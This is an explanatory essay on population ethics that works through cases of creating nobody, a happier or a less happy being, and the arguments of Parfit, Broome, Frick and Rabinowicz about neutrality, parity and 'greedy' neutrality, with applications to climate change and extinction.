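# Creating nobody, a well-off mind or a worse-off mind: three-option cases in population ethics

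## The three options and the judgments that clash

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who will ever exist, how many of them there will be and how well their lives will go. Most everyday moral thinking concerns people who will exist whatever anyone decides. But a choice about whether to have a child, or which child to have, settles whether there is anybody to benefit or harm, and principles that work well elsewhere start to give odd results. Philosophers have argued about these choices since the late 1960s, mostly using small imagined cases.

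In one such case, some people already exist, and each has a welfare of 50 whatever you do. Welfare here means how well a whole life goes for the one who lives it, and a life with welfare below zero is not worth living. You can add nobody (N), one being with higher welfare (H), or one with lower welfare whose life is still well worth living (L).

| Option | Existing people | Extra being |
|---|---|---|
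| N | 50 each | nobody |
| H | 50 each | one, at 80 |
| L | 50 each | a different one, at 40 |

H and L would create different individuals, so the one who could live at a welfare level of 40 could not live at 80 instead. Choosing H places no burden on anyone that choosing L would avoid.

Offer people these options two at a time and most of them judge as follows:

- Between N and H, you may choose either.
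- Between N and L, you may choose either.
- Between H and L, you must choose H.

With all three open, the natural verdict is that N is fine, H is fine and L is not.

Two of the pairwise judgments come almost directly from Derek Parfit's *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017). In the first case, which matches the choice between N and L, Sarah knows that any child she conceives will have a disease that kills at forty but does no harm before then, so the child's life would probably be well worth living. Most of us think she does nothing wrong by having the child. In the second, which matches the choice between H and L, Clare will have a child with the same disease if she conceives now, but if she waits two months she will have a different child who lives to eighty. Most of us think she ought to wait.

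### Why adding a happy person seems optional

Jan Narveson coined a slogan in 1973 that expresses the idea behind the first two judgments: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". John Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, quotes it as our most common intuition on the subject and calls it the intuition of neutrality. He thinks public policy reflects this intuition. When a government makes roads safer, the people it saves go on to have descendants, whose combined wellbeing will far exceed that of the people saved. Economists who put a value on road safety almost always ignore these descendants. Broome points out that a shortage of resources cannot explain this, since existing people use up resources too and we work hard to keep them alive.

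Elsewhere Broome describes a couple who know that any child of theirs would have a good life, but who have no child because they expect to be better off childless. Few people think they act wrongly. The common view is that the good life a child would have had gave them no reason to have one, not even a reason outweighed by their own interests.

Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, had already argued for this. On his reading of utilitarianism, a duty exists only on account of some person whose happiness is at stake. Not having a happy child therefore breaks no duty, because there is no such person, whereas having a child who is bound to be miserable inflicts misery on someone. He compared the duty to make people happy with the duty to keep promises, which does not oblige anyone to make as many promises as possible. He also imagined a king who tells his subjects, the Fervians,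 that their general happiness is about to rise because a city of extremely happy Martians will join the country. The average rises, but no Fervian is any happier.

So there is a strong reason not to create a miserable life, and no reason to create a life just because it would be happy. McMahan (1981) named this pair of claims the Asymmetry in *Problems of Population Theory*, and philosophers now usually call it the procreation asymmetry.

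This view has serious opponents. Even Johann Frick, who defends it in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014), thinks that a defence must answer two challenges. It must explain why we have reason to benefit existing people, for instance by saving their lives, but no reason to give someone the benefit of a good life by creating them. It must also explain why the badness of a life counts against creating it if the goodness of a life does not count in favour. It is not enough to reply that harms matter more than benefits in general, because creating a miserable person seems about as bad as making an existing person miserable, whereas creating a happy person seems to matter far less than making an existing person happy, if it matters at all.

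Parfit makes the second challenge by arguing that fifty years of suffering would be bad for the person who lived through them, even though never existing would not have been better for that person. If so, a happy life can be good for someone in the same way, and the two cases differ at most in degree. In *Adding Happy People*, Pummer accepts this consequence, and he thinks we have about as much reason to fill other planets with trillions of happy people as to prevent trillions of miserable lives. Anyone who agrees with him will reject the first judgment, and probably the second, from the start.

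### Why the happier being seems required

The third judgment rests on the non-identity problem. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, points out that if your parents had not conceived you within a month or so of when they did, you would never have existed. He then describes a 14-year-old girl who has a child now and gives him a bad start in life, though his life is still worth living. Had she waited several years, she would have had a different child with a better start. Her decision was not worse for her child, since the only alternative for him was never to exist. Yet most people who think about the case still believe it would have been better if she had waited.

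Parfit tests how strong the objection to choosing the worse-off child is by comparing two medical programmes when there is money for only one. The first would screen pregnant women for a treatable condition that disables the child they are carrying. The second would screen women before they conceive, for an untreatable condition that causes the same disability but goes away within two months, and would advise them to wait. Either programme would result in 1,000 more children a year being born without the disability. The first would cure particular children, while the second would lead to 1,000 different children being born instead. Parfit judges the programmes equally worthwhile and concludes that it makes no moral difference whether the bad effect is worse for particular people, though he reports that some people disagree. Frick thinks we need not go as far as Parfit, because withholding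 a cure may wrong somebody while choosing the worse-off child may wrong nobody. He thinks we can still hold that there is a strong reason to choose the happier child.

To explain the judgment, Parfit proposed that if two outcomes contain the same number of people, the one whose people have a lower quality of life is worse. This principle ranks H above L, but it doesn't rank N against either of them, because N contains one person fewer.

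The grounds for the separate judgments begin to diverge here. Narveson's argument requires a person whom the act affects for the worse, and there is no such person in L. Parfit points out that Clare treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers, so if Clare acts wrongly and Sarah does not, the reason must be the other child Clare could have had.

Narveson saw the difficulty and in a later essay added a rule that parents may decide whether to have a child, but if they can choose which child to have, they must have the happier one. This is almost the same as the three-option verdict. McMahan objected that nothing in Narveson's theory supports the rule, because parents who break it make no one worse off.

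McMahan also saw that "worse for people" has two readings. On the narrow reading, an act is worse for people only if there is or will be somebody for whom it is worse. On the broad reading, it is enough that some other act would have been better for people. Choosing L when H is available is then wrong, as the third judgment requires. But if giving someone a good life counts as good for that person, choosing N when H is available is also wrong on the broad reading, since H would have been better for people than adding nobody. The narrow reading leaves us free to choose N, but it gives us no objection to L.

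Current usage builds on this contrast. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* (2024) applies the label "person-affecting" to views on which, other things equal, we may but need not create people who would enjoy good lives. Narrow versions let you choose L over H. Wide versions require H. The three judgments together make up a wide view, and the trouble is to find a rationale for it that does not slide into one of McMahan's two readings. (Parfit's own "Wide Principle" is something else. It ranks outcomes by how much they benefit people, counts a good life as a benefit to the one who gets it, and so gives N a mark against it.)

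### Better and allowed

The listed pairwise judgments are all about what you may or must do. Other claims are about which outcome is better, for example that H is better than L, or that N is neither better nor worse than H. People easily slip from one kind of claim to the other, and some of the main disputes are about whether that inference is legitimate.

Broome treats neutrality as a claim about goodness, but concedes that this may misrepresent what people have in mind. A couple might do nothing wrong by not having a child, even if having one would make the world better. In another paper, Broome links goodness to wrongness with the premise that, other things being equal, anyone who passes up the chance to make the world better acts wrongly. Since a couple who choose not to have a child do nothing wrong, he concludes that adding a person is not valuable for its own sake. The argument depends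 on the first premise, which anyone who thinks some good acts go beyond duty will want to qualify.

Frick uses a weaker principle, that if one option makes the world better than another, all things considered, you have some reason to choose it, though other considerations may defeat that reason. So if there is no reason at all to create a happy person, doing so does not make the world better. Michael Tooley rejects even this principle, holding that a new happy life improves the world and yet nobody has a reason to create one. Frick replies that it is hard to see what "better" could then mean, and he seems right.

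Judgments about outcomes and judgments about acts can also differ in the choice between H and L. David Boonin agrees that choosing the worse-off child (L) makes things go much worse, but denies that an act can be wrong if it is worse for no one. Parfit answers that it is wrong to make things go much worse when some other act, such as H here, would harm nobody, violate no rights and have no other moral flaw.

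The distinction between claims about which outcome is better and claims about which acts are permissible matters because some objections to the three judgments apply to only one kind of claim. An argument about how "better than" behaves does not affect someone who makes claims only about permission. But that person still has to explain why adding an option makes a previously permissible act impermissible.

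### Four terms

A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between X and Y and between Y and Z, it also holds between X and Z. "Taller than" is transitive, but "loves" is not, since Tom may love Dick and Dick may love Harry without Tom loving Harry. Parfit gives a less obvious example of a relation that is not transitive. If we call one team better than another when it always wins their matches, then X may be better than Y, Y better than Z, and Z better than X. Most philosophers assume that "better than" is transitive when it is applied to whole outcomes.

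Completeness is the assumption that, for any two outcomes, either one is better than the other or they are exactly equally good. Height comparisons are complete in this sense because, for any two people, either one is taller or they are the same height.

Two things are on a par when neither is better and they are not exactly equal, so completeness fails. The standard example, which Broome takes from Jean-Paul Sartre, is a student in wartime France who must either stay with his mother, who desperately needs him, or leave to join the Free French. Plausibly neither choice is better. But if they were exactly equal, any small improvement to one, such as a slightly safer crossing to Britain, would make it the better choice, and it does not. Broome calls such options incommensurate, and other writers call them imprecisely equal. Parfit thought that even comparisons between two people's quality of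 life are rough in this way, which is a reason not to read too much precision into figures like 40 and 80.

A comparison or a permission is menu-dependent if it changes when you add another option to the menu (the set of options open to you) or remove one. For example, a guest who is too polite ever to take the largest slice of cake won't take the medium slice when the only other slice is small. If a large slice is added, the medium one becomes acceptable, although the slice itself hasn't changed. Manners explain the shift in this case, but many philosophers find menu-dependence much harder to accept in judgments about which of two outcomes is better.

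### Why N cannot be level with both

Now turn the three judgments into claims about which outcome is better. You have no reason to prefer N to H or H to N, so neither seems better than the other. The same goes for N and L. Then:

1. Neither N nor H is better, so by completeness they are equally good.
2. Neither N nor L is better, so they are equally good as well.
3. "Equally good" is transitive, so H and L are equally good.
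4. But H is better than L.

If the comparison were about height, N would have to be exactly as tall as two people of different heights. Broome gives a stricter version of the argument. He grants that parity would block its first two steps, then attacks parity on other grounds.

Weakening the claim about N, so that it says only that adding a happy being is no better than adding nobody, leaves open that adding one is worse. Frick shows that this leads to a stranger conclusion. He combines four claims: creating a happy life does not make an outcome better than creating none; creating a happier person is better than creating a less happy one; the goodness of an outcome depends only on what that outcome contains; and completeness. The last two let us rank all outcomes on a single scale. H ranks above L. N cannot rank below H, because H would then be better than N. So N ranks at least as high as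 H, and is therefore better than L. It follows that creating someone with a life well worth living makes things worse, which is hard to believe when that is the best life you could have created.

If we add an option in which the extra being lives at 100, the same reasoning makes N at least as good as that option, and therefore better than H as well as L. Since we can always imagine a happier life, N ends up better than creating any life, however happy. Frick notes one mathematical way to avoid contradiction, which is to suppose that the value of adding ever happier lives approaches an upper limit and that N is at or above that limit. He calls this ad hoc, and it would still mean that creating even the most blissful life makes the world worse. Almost nobody wants to give up the claim that H is better than L, and Frick can think of only one population ethicist who might, David Heyd. The disagreement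 is over which of the other three claims to reject.

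## One extra person at two possible welfare levels

H and L contain different extra people, so anyone who doubts Parfit's verdict on Clare can reject the argument by denying that H is better than L. Broome avoids this objection by using a single extra person. In his outcome A, four people exist. B and C add the same fifth person, who has a better life in B, and the other four are exactly as well off as in A. Broome's diagram has no numbers, so the figures here are only illustrative.

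| Outcome | First four people | Fifth person |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 each | does not exist |
| B | 50 each | 80 |
| C | 50 each | 40 |

Both 80 and 40 are meant to fall inside the neutral range, the span of welfare levels at which adding someone makes the world neither better nor worse. Broome thinks the intuition of neutrality has to apply to a range of levels. We aren't neutral about adding a life full of suffering, and some of us may think adding an extremely good life improves the world. But most people feel neutral about a wide range of lives between those extremes, and the range may have no upper limit.

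Creating nobody (A) cannot be exactly as good as both creating a well-off fifth person (B) and creating the same person worse off (C). If "neither better nor worse" means "equally good", and A is neither better nor worse than B or C, then B and C are equally good. But B is plainly better than C, because it is better for the fifth person and no worse for anybody else.

The last step relies on what Broome elsewhere calls the principle of personal good, which says that if two outcomes contain the same people, and one is better for somebody and at least as good for everybody else, it is the better outcome. Even people who would let you create the less happy of two different children can accept this, so the case is harder to resist than the one with H and L. Broome concludes that if "neutral" means "equally good", at most one welfare level can be neutral. Adding a life above that level makes the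 world better, and adding one below it makes the world worse. He allows that the level may depend on context, such as how many people already exist and how well off they are. But having only one neutral level in any given context is far from the view that adding people is generally neutral.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *It's Good To Create Happy People*, gives a recent version in which one button creates Bob at welfare 100 and another creates him at 10. If creating a happy person is neutral, both buttons are neutral and neither is better, because "neutral things add zero value, and zeros don't differ in value." The blogger argues that the first button is obviously better, so creating a happy person is not neutral.

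A second version has three buttons. The first creates Bob at 100. The second gives Joe, who already exists, an extra half a unit of welfare. The third creates Bob at 10 and gives Joe one extra unit. If creating Bob counts for nothing, the second button is better than the first, and the third is better than the second. But the first is clearly better than the third. Anyone who thinks "better than" is transitive has to give up the idea that creating Bob counts for nothing.

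### Frick's stronger version

These arguments count against the claim that adding a happy person has exactly zero value. Frick's four claims include only the weaker one that adding a happy person is no better than adding nobody. Even so, his sequence of ever happier lives ends with N ranked above the most blissful life imaginable.

Even David Benatar would not say that creating a blissful life with nothing bad in it makes the world worse. Benatar is an anti-natalist, someone who thinks it is generally wrong to have children. His reason is that every actual life contains some bad things that the good things cannot make up for, and Frick points out that a life with nothing bad in it would escape this objection.

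We must therefore reject one of the four claims. Rejecting the claim that adding a happy person is no better than adding nobody leads to a single neutral level, and rejecting completeness leads to parity. The remaining candidate is the claim that an outcome's goodness depends only on what the outcome itself contains. Larry Temkin calls this the Internal Aspects View, and Frick eventually rejects it in his own solution.

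### A single neutral level

Broome settles on a single neutral level. On his theory, each person who ever lives in a world adds their welfare minus the neutral level to its value. If the level is 60, the fifth person adds 20 to the value of B and subtracts 20 from the value of C. Economists call the version with a precise level critical-level utilitarianism.

If the neutral level is zero, then for any population of very happy people, some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living would be better. This is Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. If the neutral level is above zero, adding some miserable people can be better than adding a larger number of people whose lives are worth living but fall below that level. This is Gustaf Arrhenius's Sadistic Conclusion.

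Frick also thinks a level above zero is hard to motivate. The obvious reason why lives above it make the world better is that they are good for the people who live them, but that is also true of lives just below it.

Broome responds that the neutral level is vague. There is only one, but its position within a potentially wide band is indeterminate. This helps somewhat, because if the band reaches down to zero, it is no longer definitely true that adding the miserable people is better. But Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, points out that it isn't definitely false either, and it surely ought to be.

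A wide vague band can look much like a neutral range. If it runs from 20 to 90, we cannot say that adding the fifth person at 40 makes the world better, or that it makes the world worse, and the same is true at 80. The difference is that on Broome's theory at least one of those two additions definitely changes the value of the world, even though we can't say which. He concedes that this matters little to someone deciding what to do. So the vague level accounts for some of our reluctance to call an addition good or bad, but it doesn't justify the judgment that the addition is neither.

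### Parity and permissible preferences

The other solution is to say that A is on a par with both B and C. Unlike being equally good, being neither better nor worse is not transitive, so B can still be better than C. Broome agrees that this makes good sense of the example.

But Broome suspects this is an evasion. Sartre's student has to choose between his mother and his country, which are very different values, so it is unsurprising that neither option is better. Adding a person involves no such conflict between values. Whatever value people have, Broome says, one outcome contains more of it than the other.

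Rabinowicz tries to supply the missing explanation by defining value relations in terms of preferences. One thing is better than another if we must prefer it. Two things are equally good if we must be indifferent between them. They are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one. Preferring something, in this sense, can't include judging it better, because then nobody who knew that two things were on a par could permissibly prefer either.

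He then borrows Broome's formula and uses it differently. Pick any welfare level in the neutral range as your threshold, and rank worlds by adding up everyone's welfare minus that threshold. Broome thinks there is one correct threshold, although it is vague. For Rabinowicz every threshold in the range gives a permissible ranking, and one world is better than another only if all the permissible rankings agree. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 100. The first four people make the same contribution in all three outcomes, so only the fifth matters:

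| Threshold | Fifth person adds in B | Fifth person adds in C | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +60 | +20 | B, C, A |
| 60 | +20 | −20 | B, A, C |
| 90 | −10 | −50 | A, B, C |

B is above C on every row, so B is better than C. The position of A varies, so A is on a par with both. Someone undecided among thresholds from 20 to 60 would prefer B to A but have no settled preference between A and C. Creating a miserable fifth life, at −10 say, would rank below A at every threshold, so it would make the world worse. *The structure of critical sets*, by Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, examines related theories from economics called critical-band and critical-range utilitarianism.

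The model also has to deal with Broome's claim that parity and vagueness cannot be combined. The top of the neutral range is surely vague, so there will be some level, perhaps 99, at which it is indeterminate whether adding a person makes the world better but definite that it doesn't make the world worse. Broome argued for a principle that rules this out. It holds that if it is indeterminate whether X is better than Y, it must also be indeterminate whether Y is better than X. On that principle, the vagueness at the edge extends through the whole range, so no level is definitely inside it.

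Rabinowicz replies with a counterexample from Erik Carlson. Two philosophers are equally good except that one has rhetorical skill, and it is indeterminate whether rhetoric counts towards being a good philosopher, though if it does, it counts in favour. So it is indeterminate whether the one with rhetorical skill is better, but the other is definitely not better. An extra life near the top of the range has the same structure. Broome saw Carlson's paper as his book *Weighing Lives* went to press, and acknowledged the strength of the criticism in a footnote. This objection to parity therefore looks weak.

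He concedes less about permissible preferences. In a reply quoted in Qizilbash's *On Parity and the Intuition of Neutrality*, he accepts that people may have opposite preferences in matters of taste, but finds this implausible when it comes to the moral value of the world. Qizilbash answers that public morality may require particular preferences on some questions but not on this one. Rabinowicz responds that it would be dogmatic to suppose that there is only one acceptable way to rank populations.

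The model shows that the judgments about A, B and C are consistent, which is a real achievement. But I think the difficulty is that it assumes the width of the range and derives parity from it, so someone who shares Broome's puzzlement will still ask why morality leaves the threshold open. Qizilbash sees this too, and suggests that the answer may have to appeal to some complexity in comparing worlds with different people in them.

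### Parity as rough equality

Qizilbash's account starts from examples. In one, an excellent French meal and an excellent Italian meal may be on a par, since a slightly better French meal would still not be better than the Italian one. This has the same structure as Broome's case, with the Italian meal in the place of A. Pleasure may be the only value at stake, so parity doesn't always require a conflict between different values such as family and country.

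On this account, the comparison between A and B is rough because one person exists in only one of the two outcomes, which adds a dimension that is missing when we compare B with C. Qizilbash concedes that it would be ad hoc to claim that parity occurs in population cases only when we add people without affecting anyone else, but he thinks defenders of parity need not claim this.

Ruth Chang, who introduced the term "parity", has a different rationale. She argues that in a series of ever larger populations with ever lower welfare, people's lives at some point lose certain kinds of good altogether, and this difference in quality puts neighbouring populations on a par. That may help against the Repugnant Conclusion but, as Qizilbash notes, it doesn't explain why adding one person to an otherwise unchanged world should produce parity.

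His version of parity is a kind of rough equality. If two things are roughly equal, slightly improving one may not make it better than the other, but any significant improvement will. So the neutral range contains lives that are "merely satisfactory". Adding someone with a flourishing life makes the world better, and adding someone with a miserable life makes it worse.

Broome objects that this makes the range so narrow as to be insignificant, when most people think it is wide. Qizilbash replies that a great variety of lives might count as merely satisfactory, or that a life may have to be better than flourishing before adding it improves the world significantly. He also suggests that we could loosen the definition, so that a significant change in just one direction is enough to tip the balance. Then adding a miserable life can make the world worse, while adding a happy one, however happy,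 never makes it better. He accepts that this version is no longer rough equality.

The loosened version is the one that fits the procreation asymmetry, but Bentham's Bulldog has a good objection to it. Suppose we can create Tim at welfare 10, create nobody, or create Tim at welfare one trillion, and that the first two options are on a par. Ordinarily, if one of two things on a par improves vastly, it becomes the better one. You may be unable to rank a job as a lawyer against a job as a doctor, but if the lawyer's job became a trillion times better, you could. So creating Tim at a trillion should be better than creating nobody. A defender of the asymmetry has to deny this and say that creating Tim stays on a par with creating nobody however high his welfare is, though almost nothing else stays on a par through unlimited improvement.

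In Rabinowicz's model, whether creating Tim at a welfare level of a trillion makes the world better depends on the range of thresholds. If the range runs from 0 to 100, creating him is better on every threshold. If the range has no upper limit, creating nobody is better on some thresholds, however happy Tim would be. The bounded range is closer to how parity behaves in other cases, but anyone who adopts it must limit the claim that happiness never makes creating someone better to lives that are not too happy.

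### Frick's two objections

Parfit later proposed that comparisons between populations of different sizes are always imprecise. Frick calls this "different number-based imprecision" and doubts that a difference in numbers can make a comparison imprecise. It is hard to say whether Shakespeare or Bach was the greater artist because literature and music are so different, but two populations that differ only in size are not different in that way.

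Frick compares a population of three people with a population of four, where everyone has a welfare of 5. Both have the same average welfare and perfect equality, but the second has a higher total. Parfit believed that an extra worthwhile life makes an outcome better in one respect, so the second population is better in one way and worse in none. Frick asks why it shouldn't then be better overall. Parfit held that when two things are only imprecisely comparable, one can be better in one way and worse in none without being better overall. But whether these two populations are only imprecisely comparable is the point in question.

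Someone who thinks that an extra happy life adds no value in any respect can dismiss this test, but then faces an objection from Bentham's Bulldog. If creating Bob makes nobody better or worse off and nothing else is at stake, we would expect it to make no difference, rather than to produce a world that is hard to compare with the old one. A defender of parity has to find something about a new life that matters enough to make the two worlds hard to compare, but that doesn't add value.

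Frick's second objection is about miserable lives. If a difference in numbers makes two outcomes imprecisely comparable, so that adding a moderately happy person need not make the world better, then adding a mildly miserable person should not have to make it worse. The world with the miserable person might then be on a par with the world without them, but almost everyone is sure that it is worse.

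This counts heavily against parity based on numbers alone. It is a weaker objection to Rabinowicz's view, which places the bottom of the neutral range at zero or higher because adding a life worse for its owner than non-existence arguably makes the world worse. His view gives the right verdict, but only because he builds that verdict into the range.

In *Getting Personal* (2022), Rabinowicz explores a version in which the limits of the neutral range are less arbitrary. A life within the range is neither better nor worse for the person who lives it than never existing. Some lives in the range can still be better than others, because all of them are incommensurable with non-existence. This closes the awkward gap between a life being good for someone and being good for the world, but it also means that the intuition of neutrality covers fewer lives. Lives at 40 and 80 are well worth living,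 so they lie above the range, and adding either would improve the world.

Rabinowicz shows in *Personalized Neutral-Range Utilitarianism with Incommensurable Lives* that, given some additional assumptions, the new version implies a form of the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population, there is a better one in which everybody's life is barely good and also very close to being positively bad.

Frick keeps parity but derives it from facts about our reasons rather than from a difference in numbers. Broome's most serious objection is to what parity implies when adding the extra person coincides with a loss to someone else.

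## An extra person at a cost to someone else: Broome's greediness argument

If two outcomes differ only by an extra person, a defender of neutrality can say that they are on a par. Broome's second case, a version of Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox, adds a person and also makes an existing person worse off. A, B and C now stand for new outcomes.

| Outcome | The man | The woman |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | does not exist |
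| B | 80 | 30 |
| C | 60 | 70 |

The man's figures follow Broome's suggestion that he might live for eighty years in A and sixty in C. The woman's figures are illustrative. Everyone else has the same welfare in all three outcomes. Suppose that 30 and 70 both lie inside the neutral range.

1. B is A plus the woman at 30. That is a neutral addition, so B is not worse than A.
2. C is better than B. Both contain the same two people, and the woman gains 40 while the man loses 20.
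3. If A were better than C, A would also be better than B, because "better than" is transitive. But B is not worse than A. So C is not worse than A either.

You can accept that C is better than B without being a utilitarian. C has the higher total (130 against 110), its worst-off person has 60 instead of 30, and the gap between the two people is 10 instead of 50. Broome needs only the claim that some redistribution of this kind is an improvement, so anyone who finds these figures unpersuasive can choose others. It would be hard to object that the woman counts for less because she is the extra person, since she exists in both B and C.

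In C, compared with A, the man loses 20, which is bad, and the woman comes into existence at 70, which is supposed to be neutral. "A bad thing plus a neutral thing must add up to a bad thing," Broome writes, so C ought to be worse than A. Yet the three steps show that it is not. Adding the woman has cancelled the badness of the man's loss, and Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy.

C is not better than A either. Rabinowicz shows this by adding a fourth outcome, D, in which the man has 60 and the woman does not exist. A is better than D because it is better for the man. If C were better than A, it would therefore be better than D too. But it isn't, because C is just D plus the woman at a neutral level. Nor can A and C be equally good, since A would then be better than B, which it isn't. On the view that the range is neutral, A and C are on a par.

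### Cancelling gains

The same example works in reverse. If we go from C to A, the man gains 20 and the woman is never born. Broome calls this subtracting a person, and stresses that it doesn't mean killing anyone. A good change plus a neutral one should be good overall, but A is not better than C, so this time removing a person has cancelled a gain.

Adding a person can also cancel a gain. In D, the man is alone at 60. In B, he has 80 and the woman exists at 30. C is better than B but no better than D, so B can't be better than D, even though the man is 20 better off in B, nobody is worse off, and the woman's life is well worth living.

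Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, gives a general recipe for such cases. It starts with any population and adds people at the very bottom of the neutral range. It then looks for a better outcome with the same number of people as the enlarged population. This outcome may well involve large losses for the original people, but however large those losses are, it won't be worse than the original outcome.

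### Why a range is greedy and a single level is not

Suppose there is only one neutral level, and each person contributes their welfare minus that level to the value of the world. If the level is 70, adding the woman at 70 contributes nothing, so C is worse than A by the 20 that the man loses. B is worse than A by 40, because the woman's welfare of 30 is 40 below the neutral level. If the level is 30, B is exactly as good as A, and C is better than A by 20. In that case the woman's life at 70 outweighs the man's loss because it contributes 40. A neutral addition contributes zero, so it cannot outweigh any loss.

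With a neutral range, adding the woman is neutral at both 30 and 70, even though the difference between those two lives matters a great deal. Because of that difference, you can create someone at the bottom of the range, then raise them to the top while making an existing person worse off by any amount less than the value of the improvement, all without making the world worse.

Narrowing the range doesn't prevent this. If it runs only from 60 to 70, one extra person gains at most 10 by moving from bottom to top, which is too little to outweigh the man's loss of 20. Three extra people can gain 30, which is enough if we compare populations of the same size by their total welfare. If the range contains more than one level, the gains of enough extra people will outweigh a loss, so only a single-level range avoids the result.

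In Rabinowicz's model, one world is better than another only if it comes out ahead on every threshold in the range. This lets us calculate how much one person's existence can cancel. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 100. The woman at 70 then contributes between +70 and −30, depending on the threshold, so her existence can cancel a loss of up to 70 or a gain of up to 30.

If the range has no upper limit, there is no lower limit to what the extra person might contribute, so adding one happy person can cancel any gain to everybody else. This is a serious problem for anyone who removes the upper limit in order to say that creating a life, however happy, never makes the world better. On that view, a cure for every disease would not make the world better if it also led to the birth of one extra happy child.

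### Global warming

Broome had a practical reason for wanting the intuition of neutrality to be true. It would let us ignore the effects of policies on population. If neutrality is greedy, it no longer lets us do so, and he regards that as a much more serious problem than the odd arithmetic. His main example is global warming.

In 2005, Broome expected warming to cause hundreds of thousands of extra deaths a year, and tens of millions in all. *Climate Change and Population Ethics* restates his argument using newer estimates by Tamma Carleton and colleagues. On a pessimistic path for emissions, they expect climate change to cause 73 deaths per 100,000 people in 2100, or around 7 million that year. Moderately strenuous efforts to limit warming would reduce the figure to about 1.5 million.

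Warming will also change how many people ever live. People who die young have no more children, and millions will have to migrate, which affects birth rates. In Bangladesh alone, ten million people live within a metre of sea level. Broome doesn't predict whether the total will rise or fall. But he knows of no mechanism that would return the population to its earlier path, so even a small change will repeat in every generation and eventually become very large.

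If population changes were neutral in the ordinary sense, we could set them aside and conclude that warming is bad because it kills people. But because the neutrality is greedy, a large rise or fall in population may cancel the badness of the deaths. Broome concludes that we would have to regard warming as "probably not bad, but neutral". Assessing a tax reform would also be pointless, since taxes influence how many children people have. He thinks this is absurd, and so rejects the intuition as a claim about goodness.

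If neutrality is greedy, even a young person's early death may not make the world worse. Suppose a flood kills a young woman and lowers her lifetime welfare from 50 to 30, and that she would otherwise have had ten descendants with a welfare of 50 each. Suppose also that any threshold from 0 to 100 is permissible. On a threshold of 90, each descendant would have contributed −40, so their absence adds 400, far more than the 20 that the woman loses. On a threshold of 10, their absence subtracts 400. The two thresholds rank the outcomes differently, so her early death doesn't make the world worse. By the same reasoning, safer roads are not an improvement if the people they save go on to have children. Economists leave those children out when they value safety because they take them to be neutral, but greedy neutrality undermines those valuations.

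Warming also does other damage, which makes the result less certain. Suppose that 100 billion people would live without warming, at an average welfare of 50, and that warming reduces the number to 90 billion. If it also lowers their average welfare by 4, warming is better on the highest thresholds, so it is not worse overall. If it lowers the average by 6, warming is worse on every threshold. Broome says that the result depends on the figures, including the width of the range, and his "probably" rests on the guess that the change in population will be large compared with the harm. If the range had no upper limit, though, a fall in population would cancel a loss of any size.

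These sums compare populations of the same size by their total welfare, even if they contain different people. Steele thinks that Broome assumes a more thoroughly person-affecting version of neutrality, and that adding this kind of comparison makes neutrality less greedy. The difference matters a great deal for climate policy. Who is born depends on when conception happens, so a policy that affects the whole economy will soon change the identity of almost everyone. A view that can compare outcomes only for people who exist in both would give very little guidance about the next century, whatever the size of the population.

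### Extinction

Steele's own concern is longtermism, the view that moral decisions must take account of consequences even in the very distant future. Longtermists give great weight to small risks of human extinction because so many people could live later. The philosopher Kieran Setiya objects that this reasoning fails if extra lives are neutral. Most of us, he says, think world peace is better than the death of 99 per cent of humanity, which is better than extinction. Many of us also see a bigger gap between peace and mass death than between mass death and extinction, whereas longtermists think the second gap is much bigger.

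Neutrality removes the large gap between mass death and extinction, but Steele points out that it also makes world peace plausibly incommensurable with extinction. Peace would be an enormous gain for everyone alive and would lead to a great many excellent lives, but those lives are neutral and there are enough of them to cancel the gain. Steele thinks this cancelling of gains is arguably the most disturbing feature of neutrality, and the example supports her. If excellent lives lie above the neutral range, a defender of neutrality can still say that peace is better than extinction. But the defender must then agree that creating excellent lives makes the world better, and Setiya's objection to the longtermists loses much of its force.

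Broome observes that many people who are attracted to neutrality also think extinction would be very bad. One way to hold both views is to say that humanity's survival matters for a reason unrelated to the number of happy lives. In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) explores the idea that humanity has final value (value for its own sake), and that trying to sustain it is the appropriate response. That might explain why extinction is bad, but it doesn't help with taxes or road safety, where humanity's survival isn't at stake.

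### Two meanings of "neutral"

Rabinowicz accepts that neutrality is greedy but denies that there is anything wrong with this. He thinks the objection confuses two meanings of "neutral". In one sense, a neutral thing leaves the value of the world exactly as it was, so adding it together with something bad should make the world worse (unless the two interact in some special way). In the other sense, a neutral thing doesn't, on its own, make the world better or worse. Adding the woman at 30 is neutral only in the second sense, because B is not exactly as good as A. So there is no reason to expect that adding her, together with the man's loss, makes the world worse.

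He makes the distinction precise by defining a strongly neutral change as a neutral change that also preserves every ranking. If one world is better than, worse than or equally as good as another, it remains so after the change. By definition, a strongly neutral change can't be greedy. Rabinowicz agrees with Broome that adding people is not strongly neutral, and he defends only the weaker claim that it is neutral.

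His model shows how the weaker claim works in Broome's case:

| Threshold | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 70 | 90 | C, B, A |
| 40 | 40 | 30 | 50 | C, A, B |
| 60 | 20 | −10 | 10 | A, C, B |

C is above B on every row, as it should be. A is above B on some rows and below it on others, and the same goes for A and C, with the switch at a threshold of 50. Someone could prefer either A or C without making a mistake.

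So greediness doesn't make the view inconsistent, though the view may still be a poor account of the original intuition. In *Climate Matters* (2012), Broome's definition of the intuition includes the stronger idea that, if the extra people's welfare is within the range, an outcome that is better for existing people is better, and one that is worse for them is worse. Qizilbash replies that this goes beyond the core intuition, which covers only additions that affect nobody else. Defenders of parity never meant to defend the stronger claim, so refuting it doesn't undermine their position. Broome treats the claim as an essential part of the intuition and thinks that refuting one part is enough to refute the whole.

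Broome seems to be right about what people ordinarily think. Parents who say that having a third child is neither good nor bad for the world do not expect the child's existence to stop a pay rise or a cured illness from being an improvement. They think they can leave the child's welfare out of the calculation. Narveson's slogan suggests the same thing. Rabinowicz and Qizilbash have shown that a weaker claim survives Broome's argument, but it can't justify ignoring changes in population, which is what made neutrality useful.

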